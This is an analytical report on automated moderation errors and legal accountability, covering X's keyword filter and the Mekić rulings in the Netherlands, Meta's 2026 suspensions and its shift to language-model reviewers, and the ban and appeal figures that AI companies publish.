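The court described a system that restricts accounts for using certain words. The plain word for abuse material is a poor proxy for abuse, because people who trade in the material have strong reason to avoid the word, while journalists, police officers and politicians can hardly discuss the subject without it. Suppose 1,000 public posts contain the word and five of them promote abuse. A filter that flags all 1,000 would catch all five, but 99.5% of its flags would be wrong. Neither of the 2024 rulings includes the actual error rate of X's filter.

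X said it had safeguards meant to protect journalists and researchers. It told the court that Mekić was both when it suggested that he might want to write about its systems. Even if the safeguards worked, they would not protect everyone else who discusses the law, and X would have to decide who counts as a journalist.

The evidence suggests a false positive rather than a decision to silence a critic. The court found that no person took part in the decision to restrict the account, and X lifted the restriction after a review. X denied acting on a tip. Mekić said that several organizations had contacted X to ask about the restriction, but the court found too little evidence of this. A filter that reacts to a word should also catch a supporter of the law who writes "stop *kinderporno*", so it burdens both sides of the debate. A matched-pair test could have checked this, but neither party offered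 one. However, most of the evidence comes from X, and Mekić needed X's internal records to check it.

Part of the harm came from how X designed the penalty. X says its "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach" approach makes posts that break its rules harder to find. In Mekić's case, it hid his whole account before anyone had checked whether the post broke a rule. Acting quickly makes sense against real abuse material, but X could have held back only the one post while someone reviewed it.

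### The ruling on contract and the Digital Services Act

Mekić represented himself under the European Small Claims Procedure, which covers claims of up to €5,000. X objected that setting up a proper contact point for users would cost more than that. In its ruling of 5 July 2024, the Amsterdam district court counted only the value of Mekić's own claim toward the limit (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). Otherwise, hardly anyone could use the procedure against a large company.

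Mekić paid $9.68 a month for a Premium account. X argued that he still had access to the main functions, and that its terms let it stop paid services "at any time and for any reason". The judge held that X could not rely on these terms because they were unfair under EU consumer law. The judge agreed that preventing the spread of child pornography would justify a restriction, but Mekić's post contained none, and the filter's mistake did not excuse X. The company had to pay him $1.87, roughly the price of six days' subscription.

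Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts a user's content must tell the user

- what it has done and for how long,
- which facts it relied on and whether it used automated means,
- which law or contract term the content broke, and
- how to challenge the decision.

X argued that this duty covers only restrictions on specific content, whereas it had restricted an entire account. The judge replied that hiding an account also hides its content. X also pointed to the messages it had sent. But the October reply did not mention a restriction, the November email was too general (and X could not prove that Mekić had received it), and even the lawyers' letter did not explain how to challenge the decision. Finally, X argued that the number of posts on its platform made it unreasonable to expect such notices. The judge answered that the DSA places heavier duties on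 large platforms than on smaller ones.

Article 12 requires a contact point where users can reach a service quickly and directly, not only through automated tools. Mekić said he got a reply from one form that there was no restriction, and an error from another when he tried to object to a restriction. X said its help center listed an email address. The judge found this insufficient and gave X two weeks to provide Mekić with a proper contact point or pay a penalty of €100 a day, up to €100,000.

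Mekić won less than some summaries suggest. The judge concluded that X had breached Article 17, but refused to declare this formally or to order a statement of reasons, because Mekić already knew why X had restricted him. The judge awarded the $1.87 for breach of contract, so the award offers little to users who pay nothing. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, instead calls it the first damages award under the DSA. Data protection law may offer non-paying users more. Leerssen mentions a Belgian decision that awarded €27,279 to Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, because Meta had wrongly restricted his visibility without telling him.

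### The ruling on automated decisions

The district court had ruled on data protection a day earlier, on 4 July. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and to know where the data came from and who received it. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, Article 22 allows software to make it alone only in certain circumstances. The person must normally be able to ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to useful information about the logic of such a decision.

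X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision, because people had set the filter's parameters. The court rejected this argument, under which hardly any software would fall under the law. A restriction is automated if no person takes part in the decision to impose it. A later review counts as human intervention only if the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. The Dutch childcare model sent its selections to an employee, but X's filter acted before anybody had looked at Mekić's post.

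The court also found the effects serious enough. Mekić used the account to promote himself professionally, so losing reach could affect his work. A suspected link to child abuse could also have led X to report him to NCMEC, an American organization that fights child abuse, and he might then have been refused entry to the United States. This second reason is rather speculative. X denied reporting him, and the court rejected his request for data about any such report because he offered too little evidence that one existed.

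The court accepted that X may restrict an account while it investigates. It faulted X only for failing to inform Mekić, and did not forbid the filter. A day later, the judge in the contract case held that the same restriction was a breach of contract. Both rulings can be right, since a company may have good reason to act quickly and still owe a paying customer compensation for its mistake. But X has little financial reason to improve the filter if each error costs it $1.87.

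The court gave X one month to hand over the data, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. The order covered the factors behind the restriction, any "reputation scores" and labels on the account, and Mekić's record in Guano, X's internal log of the actions it takes on each account. X denied using scores and labels, but the court did not believe it, because Mekić had produced images of labels on accounts. X also denied having blacklists, and the court refused Mekić's request about them because he could not show that he was on one. A user may need evidence of a secret list before a court will order a company to reveal it.

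### Secrecy and the appeal of April 2026

X's main defense in court in 2024 was that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, which it feared Mekić would publish. The court replied that X had barely supported this claim and had not linked it to particular data. It also noted that Mekić had never asked for the algorithm and had no right to it.

That August X offered Mekić some information if he signed a nondisclosure agreement, and he refused. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that in March 2025 the district court upheld the daily penalties, finding that X could have complied but chose not to. Mekić had said he would not collect the money for the time being. X also released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), Mekić had received only about 10%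 of his data.

On appeal, X argued that if Mekić could see his log, real offenders could ask for theirs. They could then compare those logs with their posts and work out which words had triggered the filter, which would help them evade detection.

Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) argued for full disclosure in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an opinion written for the appeal. They replied that the log records the results of moderation, not the logic behind it, and that nobody would be surprised to learn that X watches for the word *kinderporno*. Offenders can already check whether their posts show up in search. X could also refuse a particular request, for example from someone it suspects of a crime.

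They add that modern detection systems are often too complex to reconstruct from logs. That point is weak here, because a filter that reacts to certain words is among the easiest to reconstruct. An offender who learned that an obscure code word had triggered the filter would pick another, which is a good reason to withhold that word from that offender but not to withhold whole categories of data from everyone.

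Preventing crime also accounts for very little of X's moderation. Irion and colleagues count 1,506 moderation actions on legal grounds in the Netherlands in the six months to March 2025, compared with about 4.5 million under X's own terms. About 97% of the actions under X's terms were for "Platform Manipulation and Spam". The opinion adds that detecting fraud is a very different interest from removing political remarks that advertisers dislike, and that a court should consider this difference when weighing claims of secrecy.

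The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the unredacted notes themselves and assessed X's claims section by section.

| Data in the log | May X withhold it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation labels, such as "not suitable for work" | No | X described only a general risk of evasion |
| Advertising labels | No | They show a level of reliability, not how the system works |
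| Spam filter labels | No | They are few and partly outdated, and X showed no concrete risk |
| Account security data | No | They add little to what Mekić already knew |
| Technical data | No | X gave only general reasons |
| Names of employees | Yes | They are other people's personal data, and Mekić did not want them |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes, but X must give the day | Bots could exploit knowledge of how fast X responds |

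X must therefore disclose nearly all of the log or pay €4,000 a day. It may withhold the exact times because it could explain how someone would misuse them. Judges can read the material before the other side does, so a company can defend a secret without first revealing it to the other side. The EU's highest court endorsed this approach in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet. As Irion and colleagues explain, the court held that a company must explain the particular decision in terms a layperson can understand, but need not hand over the mathematical formula.

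### What a duty to give reasons can repair

A proper notice on 11 October would have let Mekić object at once, and a person might have corrected the mistake within hours. The notice would also have helped X, because nobody would have had grounds to link the restriction to an opinion piece that came out two days later. Even when a company gives a pretext, a specific reason lets the user check it against the records.

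But a notice does not change the filter, and neither of the 2024 rulings required X to stop restricting accounts over a word. The next person to share such a headline may lose reach in the same way. Public interest in a news story can also fade within five days. An explanation may discourage debate, because users who learn which word got them hidden may avoid it. And nobody can tell from one person's explanation whether the filter restricts critics of the law more often than its supporters.

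The duty also works only if platforms obey it or users notice when they don't. Mekić's restriction was fairly easy to prove because anyone could search for his name. Leerssen points out that a lower place in recommendations is much harder to detect, so users will need help from regulators, auditors and researchers with access to the platforms' data. Leerssen accepts that writing reasons for each of the millions of decisions platforms make every day could be very costly, but considers this a distant worry while so many platforms ignore the duty.

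He also treats the case as a warning about the proposed EU law, because a filter meant to catch abuse material caught criticism of the plan to require such filters. The example is apt, but it is weak evidence about systems that compare images with known abuse material, which make different mistakes from a filter that searches public posts for words.

Mekić spent two and a half years in court over a restriction that lasted five days. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch junior justice minister, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in June 2026 that X had to comply with the appeal ruling immediately, but that enforcing it was up to the parties. In March 2025, the Dutch consumer regulator had rejected Mekić's request to act against X. Van Bruggen defended the regulator's freedom to give a complaint less priority when a civil court is already hearing the dispute.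 Users who sue a platform may therefore be less likely to get a regulator's help, and few of them could argue their own case as Mekić did.

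## Meta's automated suspensions in 2026

In October 2026 Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, which organizes protests against President Trump. Instagram's owner, Meta, eventually blamed how fast a piece of software had been reading pages, whereas X had restricted Danny Mekić because of a word in his post. That month Meta also had to defend restrictions on the accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, before the country's electoral court. It attributed both cases to technical errors. Meanwhile, Meta was replacing human reviewers with language models, and users in several countries complained that they had lost their accounts and could not reach a person to get them back.

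### The suspension of the No Kings account

On Saturday 17 October, the No Kings Coalition held events across the United States to encourage early voting in the 3 November midterm elections. Instagram hid the coalition's page at around 1:30 pm Eastern Time, at the height of the events. The coalition's open letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gives the rest of the timeline (No Kings Coalition, 2026). The page reappeared at 3:03 pm, and Meta admitted by email that it had wrongly taken the account offline. The coalition's staff could not get back into the account until 5:41 pm, more than four hours after the suspension.

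Meta gave its first public explanation just after 6 pm, when spokesperson Andy Stone apologized for the error and said that accounts that "post, share or comment at very high frequencies" can trigger automated systems. The coalition replied that in the previous 24 hours "we posted only a handful of times and livestreamed to thousands" (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*).

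The next day Stone gave a different cause. He said a Claude tool had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the normal rate, and that this had set off Meta's network security systems. Claude is an AI model from Anthropic. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, Stone said these abrupt, sequential requests looked like bot traffic rather than a person browsing. About an hour after the suspension, an automated review found it was a mistake.

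The coalition says Meta restored the page "only after intense public backlash", but Meta credits the automated review. If Meta's timeline is right, the page stayed hidden for about half an hour after the review cleared it.

### How request rates reveal bots

Whenever someone opens a profile or scrolls through a hashtag, the app sends requests to Instagram's servers, which can record which account made each request, what it requested and when. The rate and sequence of these requests help to identify bots. People browse irregularly, pausing and going back, while a program working through a list tends to request one item after another at short, even intervals. Companies have good reason to look for this pattern, since bots that copy pages in bulk put a load on the servers and can harvest personal data.

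Suppose a campaign uses an AI tool to read the comments and posts that mention it, and the tool normally opens 200 pages an hour. On the day of a big protest, four times as many people mention the campaign, so the tool opens 800 pages an hour, with much faster bursts. A detector that compares each account with its own past will detect the jump, even though the protest caused it. This kind of detector is therefore most likely to flag an account wrongly on the day the account matters most, as it would for a football club on the day of a final.

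Software that works for an honest user sends the same requests as a scraper. They differ in what happens to the pages afterward, which Instagram doesn't see. A scraper may sell the pages, while the campaign's tool may summarize them for a volunteer. A hijacked account could also produce the same traffic.

Automation used to be a better proxy for abuse than it is now. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 accounts a day for machine-like bursts of activity, and 950 of them belong to scrapers. Then 5% of the flags are wrong. If another 900 honest users start using AI tools that produce the same bursts, 950 of 1,900 flags are wrong, so the error rate rises to 50% even though the detector hasn't changed.

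The penalty also did more than the stated problem required. Meta could have dealt with the load by slowing the requests or disconnecting the tool, and hiding the coalition's page from the public did nothing further to reduce it. Meta could reasonably defend the harsher response if it suspected that someone had hijacked the account, because hiding a hijacked page protects its followers, but Stone's quoted statements do not mention hijacking.

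### Error or political judgment

Shifting explanations can be a sign of pretext, and Meta's changed from writing too much to reading too much. But Stone may well have given the most common cause on Saturday evening, before the engineers had found the real one. Server logs would confirm or refute the second explanation, and the coalition's staff know whether they were using such a tool. In their letter, dated the day after Stone's second statement, they ask Meta to release the enforcement logs but neither confirm nor deny that anyone on the team used Claude.

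Neither a fault confined to one account nor an alarm about that account's reading would explain two of the reports. The coalition says that the hashtag #NoKings stopped loading on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon. *Reject Tech Billionaire Influence on Elections*, a petition from the progressive campaign group Indivisible, alleges that independent creators who drew attention to the suspension also had posts removed. However, a hashtag page can fail under heavy traffic, and the petition gives no examples.

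Legum presents the suspension as part of a wider pattern. In September, Instagram suspended Albanian groups that were protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and Meta said it had disabled those accounts "by mistake" as well. Meta has given money to Trump's inauguration and to his White House ballroom. In October 2025, it took down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department asked it to. But Legum's list includes only people on one side, and Meta may have made similar mistakes with Trump's supporters. Legum asked Meta whether the administration had contacted it about No Kings, and Meta did not answer that question.

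Five Democratic senators put the same question to Zuckerberg on 22 October. Prokerala's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026) notes that their letter does not establish that the government directed the suspension. IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026) likewise says nobody has shown that Meta deliberately targeted the group. A false positive is the best explanation on the public record, but the evidence for it is mostly Meta's own account. Meta could make that explanation much stronger by releasing the logs.

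Values may have entered earlier, when Meta decided whom to protect from its own detectors. Under its cross-check program, Meta can designate important civic organizations so that a person reviews any penalty against them before it takes effect. A detector's mistakes take effect on other accounts without that review. The Oversight Board (2026), a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked why No Kings was not in the program. If Meta listed more groups from one side of politics, even a neutral detector would silence the other side more often. The coalition's letter asked how these lists treat Trump and his allies, which seems to be one of its best questions.

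Fourteen attorneys general, led by William Tong of Connecticut, wrote to Meta on 26 October. They asked whether human reviewers took part in the suspension and which other legitimate election-related accounts Meta had suspended, according to *CT Attorney General Tong Urges Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* in Greenwich Free Press. Tong said Meta should be able to handle a surge of traffic from a "widely publicized day of action". The criticism is fair even if the suspension was an honest error, because Meta knew the date in advance.

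### Account bans and the move to language models

The No Kings account was back within an afternoon, but users with less publicity often wait months. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal with her husband. In March 2026, when the couple had nearly a million followers, Meta notified Hanson that it had marked their accounts for deletion because they broke its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

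That same month, Meta announced that it would have AI do more of the work of deciding which accounts break its rules. It later laid off thousands of employees, including some who had done that work. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. For some types of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90% by the end of the year. Some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight.

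Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. It also says older AI tools banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new tools.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) reports that Meta found it had wrongly banned two of the five accounts, including the Hansons', and had good reason to ban a third. Hackers had taken over the other two and broken child safety rules, so Meta considered those bans correct but restored the accounts to their owners. By Meta's findings, four of the five owners had done nothing wrong. The newspaper presumably chose striking cases, so they are weak evidence about bans in general.

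One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Its head, Athenia Rodney, lives in Atlanta but had received warnings about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. Meta then accused her of sharing child exploitation material and banned six of her accounts. She sent in identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success. Sponsors who looked up the group found a new page with 500 followers and doubted that the group was 17 years old. The detector may have been right about the account, since somebody had used the account to break the rules, but Meta penalized the victim of the break-in.

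### What Meta's error figures leave out

Meta's two percentages can both be true even if more innocent people lose their accounts, because "errors" may include missed violations as well as wrong penalties. Suppose human reviewers handle a batch of cases with 1,000 real violations. They catch 700, miss 300 and wrongly penalize 200 innocent users, which makes 500 errors. A model that catches 10% more violations catches 770 and misses 230. If it also makes 13% fewer errors, it makes 435 in total, and 205 of those are wrong penalties, up from 200.

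| | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 700 | 770 |
| Violations missed | 300 | 230 |
| Innocent users penalized | 200 | 205 |
| Total errors | 500 | 435 |

If Meta counted only wrong penalties as errors, the figure would instead fall from 200 to 174. Readers cannot tell from the two percentages which definition Meta used.

They also don't show which groups are wrongly penalized. Suppose that under human review 190 of the 200 wrong penalties fell on speakers of major languages and 10 on speakers of a small one. If the model's 174 wrong penalties were split 150 and 24, the total would be 13% lower, but speakers of the small language would receive more than twice as many. A language model might judge reclaimed slurs or a small community's slang less accurately than people do, or more accurately if, for instance, the human reviewers didn't speak the language.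 Only separate figures for each group would show which is true.

A count of errors also gives the same weight to a wrongly deleted comment and the loss of a business with a million followers. The comparison is with human reviewers, so it does not show whether users are better off than they were under the older AI tools that banned the Hansons.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, found in October that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. According to Wallace, the institute called relying on these systems as the main safeguard during an election "an untested proposition". Meta's improvement may well be real, but outsiders cannot check it.

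### When software answers the appeal

An appeal is useful when the second reviewer is likely to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose a company wrongly bans 100 people, who all appeal. If the second reviewer judges independently and gets one case in ten wrong, about ten people will stay banned. If the company sends the appeals back to the same model with the same information, nearly all 100 may stay banned, because the model will probably repeat its mistakes. A different model would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

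More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* describes Jasmine Ault, who lost 20 years of photos and contacts when Meta disabled her accounts. She could talk only to AI chatbots, which closed her case without letting her appeal. Roberto Suarez, an influencer with more than 500,000 followers, got his account back, then lost it again within weeks over an alleged copyright violation. Meta restored it a second time after the New York Times asked about it.

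The Hansons, Rodney and Suarez all succeeded once a newspaper took up their cases. This suggests that a person at Meta could see the mistake fairly quickly, but the normal appeals process did not get their cases to one. Automated support can also make things worse. In May, hackers exploited a flaw in Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, and as Rodney found, the owner of a hacked account may end up banned.

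None of these stories suggests that Meta disapproved of anyone's opinions. The Hansons taught English, and their case looks like plain error, as does Suarez's. But complaints like these cannot show whether some groups suffer more such errors than others.

### Lula's accounts and the electoral court

In Brazil, Lula's presidential campaign accused Meta of using biased algorithms and AI restrictions to help his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. On 10 October, ahead of the runoff on 25 October, the campaign asked the Superior Electoral Court to act against the company. In that petition and later filings, it said Meta had limited the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited Meta's automatic translations, one of which had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!".

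A translation model could make this mistake without bias toward either candidate, even though the result looks damning. "Presidiário" and "presidente" begin with the same six letters, and "future president" is a far more common phrase than "future prisoner". Submitting the same comment with Lula's name in it would test for bias. If the software translated "presidiário" correctly for Lula and wrongly for Bolsonaro, the name would be affecting the result. Even then, the cause might be the model's training text, since Lula, unlike Bolsonaro, has been in prison.

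The restrictions are more serious. According to the Oversight Board, Meta had over-enforced its fraud policies against Lula's advertising accounts, so the rule at issue was again about system health. According to the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, employees at Meta admitted in messages to one another that the company was restricting Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's. According to the story's headline, engineers spoke of technical faults. If the report is accurate, the messages are strong evidence that enforcement affected the two men's accounts unequally. They are also mild evidence against a deliberate plan, because engineers carrying one out would have little reason to look for faults.

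On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. It found Meta's first response insufficient, and on 19 October it gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. According to the Associated Press, as quoted by Legum, it called them "unrelated global technical glitches". In its filing Meta listed 17 measures, including a promise to have a person review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

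Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. If true, this counts against a simple bias toward Bolsonaro. But the campaign had an obvious motive to complain, because its opponent had just accused it of benefiting from Meta's help, so its claim needs independent evidence.

Electoral prosecutors said that Meta had only partly obeyed the court's orders and, among other things, had not fully explained how its AI tool handles posts about each candidate. They argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation. That variation alone does not rule out a technical fault, which can easily affect one candidate more than another, for instance because his campaign buys more advertisements or because opponents report him more often. For the same reason, showing that the cause was technical would not prove that Meta treated the candidates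 equally.

Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of the valid votes. As of 3 November, the court had not decided whether to fine Meta, and a separate civil suit that federal prosecutors filed on 21 October was pending. The record so far supports the conclusion that faulty enforcement had unequal effects, but it does not establish that anyone at Meta meant to help Bolsonaro. The company's incomplete answers to the court have made that harder to rule out.

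### Queer and progressive accounts in Germany

Complaints in Germany concern identity more than political party. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Stroebele Romero, 2026), an article on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, reports accusations that Meta is censoring queer and progressive users. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found in May that Instagram had blocked two of his accounts, one for a podcast on queer and migrant life and one for a service that lends equipment to queer and trans artists. Meta had blocked them because they were linked to his Facebook account, which it had already taken down. Its email about the Facebook account gave no specific reason. When he clicked on the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he had not sent any.

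PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg-based platform for artists, lost its Instagram page. Its founder, Ann Austin, said the work of thousands was lost with it. She paid for Meta's Verified subscriptions only to get human support, but she reached a person just once, and they could not help. Festivals began to question whether the platform was stable, and some stopped replying. In the spring, several Berlin clubs also lost their Instagram pages and said Meta had given no reason.

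Meta told netzpolitik.org that it does give reasons, as EU law requires. It also says that it disables accounts only for persistent violations or serious safety risks, such as child abuse material or calls for violence. This is hard to reconcile with Soza Martínez's statement that Meta had never objected to his content before. In March, Meta had said that people would still play a central role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account bans. Meta did not answer when Stroebele Romero asked whether a person is guaranteed to review each appeal, and how an appeal can work if the system that imposed the ban also decides it.

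These cases show poor explanations and appeals that don't work. They are weaker evidence that suspensions affect queer and progressive accounts more than others, because nobody knows how many comparable accounts without those ties Meta disabled. The same article quotes Thomas Gericke, a business consultant who advertised on Instagram, as saying that the AI bans people "for the wildest reasons". Links between accounts also inflate the count. One mistake on Facebook took down both of Soza Martínez's projects, so a tally of closed queer accounts would record two or three losses from a single decision by Meta.

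Meta could be penalizing these groups more often without meaning to. For example, hostile users may report them more, or a model may misread the words they use about themselves. A nightclub might also have broken a published rule on sexual content, which would make its ban an openly stated value judgment rather than a hidden one. Without the reasons for the bans, neither the club nor anyone else can tell which of these happened.

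### The Oversight Board on account bans

A few months earlier, the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. It was the Board's first case about a whole account. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that the user's posts included visual threats of violence against a female journalist, anti-gay slurs against politicians and racist content. The Board still had "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts.

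Meta normally gives an account a strike for each violation and increases the penalty as strikes add up. But according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, Meta can also disable accounts case by case, outside the strike system, and it bans accounts that show a clear intent to break its rules. Judging intent leaves far more room for a reviewer's own views than counting violations does. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta’s own Oversight Board raises “due process concerns”* (2026), Facebook and Instagram also treat repeated violations differently, and one of Instagram's main warnings, a limit on livestreaming, does not apply to accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. Users with small accounts may therefore miss a warning that users with larger ones would get.

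The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* reports more than 750 public comments, in addition to many earlier complaints from people who had lost their accounts. The Oversight Board (2026) recommended that Meta let users give written reasons for an appeal, prioritize human review in borderline cases and publish detailed figures on account bans. Meta had referred the case to the Board and said it found it hard to respect political speech while applying its account-disabling rules to repeatedly abusive users.

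In a newer case, Meta openly based a ban on values. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organization. The account had posted nothing else. Two users reported it, a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rule on dangerous organizations, and Meta disabled the account in February 2026. Meta reasoned that a profile picture, unlike an ordinary post, signals what an account is for. People can disagree about whether a picture and a name justify a permanent ban, but they know which rule Meta applied and why, an explanation Soza Martínez and Austin did not have. The Board also invited the public to comment.

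### Why outsiders need data on comparable accounts

Outsiders mostly see the accounts Meta suspended. They would also need to see similar accounts it left alone to distinguish between error, unequal effect and political judgment.

Suppose Instagram has 1,000 protest accounts and 1,000 sports accounts, and its bot detector reacts to sudden surges in traffic. All the surges are legitimate, so every suspension is an error. The question is why the errors are split between the two groups the way they are.

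| What is going on | Protest accounts with a surge | Of these, suspended | Sports accounts with a surge | Of these, suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall evenly | 100 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Protest groups have more surges | 400 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| The system treats protest groups more harshly | 100 | 20 | 100 | 5 |

In both the second and third rows, the public sees 20 suspended protest groups and five suspended sports clubs. In the second row, the detector suspends 5% of surging accounts regardless of who owns them, while in the third it suspends 20% of surging protest groups and 5% of surging clubs. Telling the two apart requires the number of surging accounts that stayed up, which only Meta has. Even the third row would not prove a political motive, because the cause might be, for example, a list of protected accounts that happens to include more sports clubs.

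In practice, outsiders know even less than is assumed in the table, because they hear only about suspensions that someone complains about. They are more likely to read about a protest group with allies in the Senate than about a small club, which may just open a new account.

Brazil comes closest to a proper comparison, because two candidates were running in the same election on the same platforms and a court could order Meta to answer. But two campaigns are a tiny sample, and they may have differed in spending, posting and how many people reported them. Comparing each campaign's accounts with accounts of similar size and activity elsewhere would also test Meta's claim that the faults were global, because global faults should have hit many such accounts with no connection to Brazilian politics.

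Without revealing its detection thresholds, Meta could publish, for each type of automated penalty, how many accounts its systems flagged, how many it penalized and how many it later restored, broken down by country, language and kind of organization. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board called for public measures of Meta's election work. In October 2026 it said that Meta still cites totals, such as the number of accounts removed, and has not yet published figures that show how well its enforcement works or where it fails.

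## How AI companies ban their own users

Meta blamed the No Kings suspension on a tool that ran on Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also ban users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In October, OpenAI banned a security researcher who had been studying a television at home, and apologized 11 days later. In November, an Anthropic rule against cruelty to its models took effect.

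### Several offenses, one penalty

AI companies close accounts for very different reasons, including to enforce system-health rules against fraud and account reselling. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Companies also close accounts that dealers open in bulk to resell, because resold accounts let buyers get around usage limits.

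Other bans enforce rules about location. Anthropic's Supported Region Policy excludes people based on where they are, regardless of their opinions or behavior. Someone who breaks only that policy may have used Claude just for harmless tasks such as homework.

Bans for attempted harm can come closer to judging views. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that later in August, OpenAI banned a "cluster" of accounts that it linked to a pro-Russia influence operation. A sincere supporter of the Russian government could write the same sentences, so the ban is neutral only if the reason for it is deception. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) makes deception the test. It puts the company's rules on fake accounts and disguised authorship in one section, which applies whether the purpose is political or commercial. As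 written, the section would also forbid a network of fake accounts that praised NATO.

Finally, some rules govern conduct, such as Anthropic's bans on bullying people and on glorifying animal cruelty. These rules are based on values, even though many people would support them.

The penalties are the same for all of these offenses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn a user it suspects of a breach, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. The company's transparency page holds it to a stricter standard, under which it may act if it learns that a user has broken a rule, so suspicion alone would not be enough.

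### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic (2026) reports on that transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans from January to June 2026. Anthropic (2025) reported the same three measures for late 2024, and its updates of August 2025 and January 2026 cover the periods in between.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
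|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. A surge in fake accounts, stricter detection, or growth in the number of users could explain the increase. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so readers cannot tell what caused it.

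Until August 2025 the page described the total as covering only bans for breaching the Usage Policy. Since January 2026 it has also named the consumer terms, the commercial terms and the Supported Region Policy. This new wording does not explain the big jump, because it came earlier and Anthropic may have been counting these other bans all along.

A company can greatly change how it enforces its value rules without much change in its total number of bans. Suppose 0.1% of the 11.4 million bans, or 11,400, were for breaking conduct rules. If Anthropic then banned ten times as many people under those rules, the total would rise by about 103,000, or less than 1%. Ordinary swings in the number of fake accounts would change the total by much more.

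### What one reversal in ten means

In the 2026 figures, about one appeal in ten succeeded, but this rate can't be applied to all bans because more than 96% of them did not lead to an appeal, and the people who appeal are not typical of those banned. A developer who has lost a paid account will probably appeal, while a dealer who opened 10,000 accounts with a script will not appeal every ban. Some people appeal more than once, so fewer than 398,000 people may have appealed.

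If everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned appealed and won, 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans were wrong, or about 0.4%. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million were wrong. The true number could be above this range if reviewers upheld mistaken bans, or below it if they forgave real violations.

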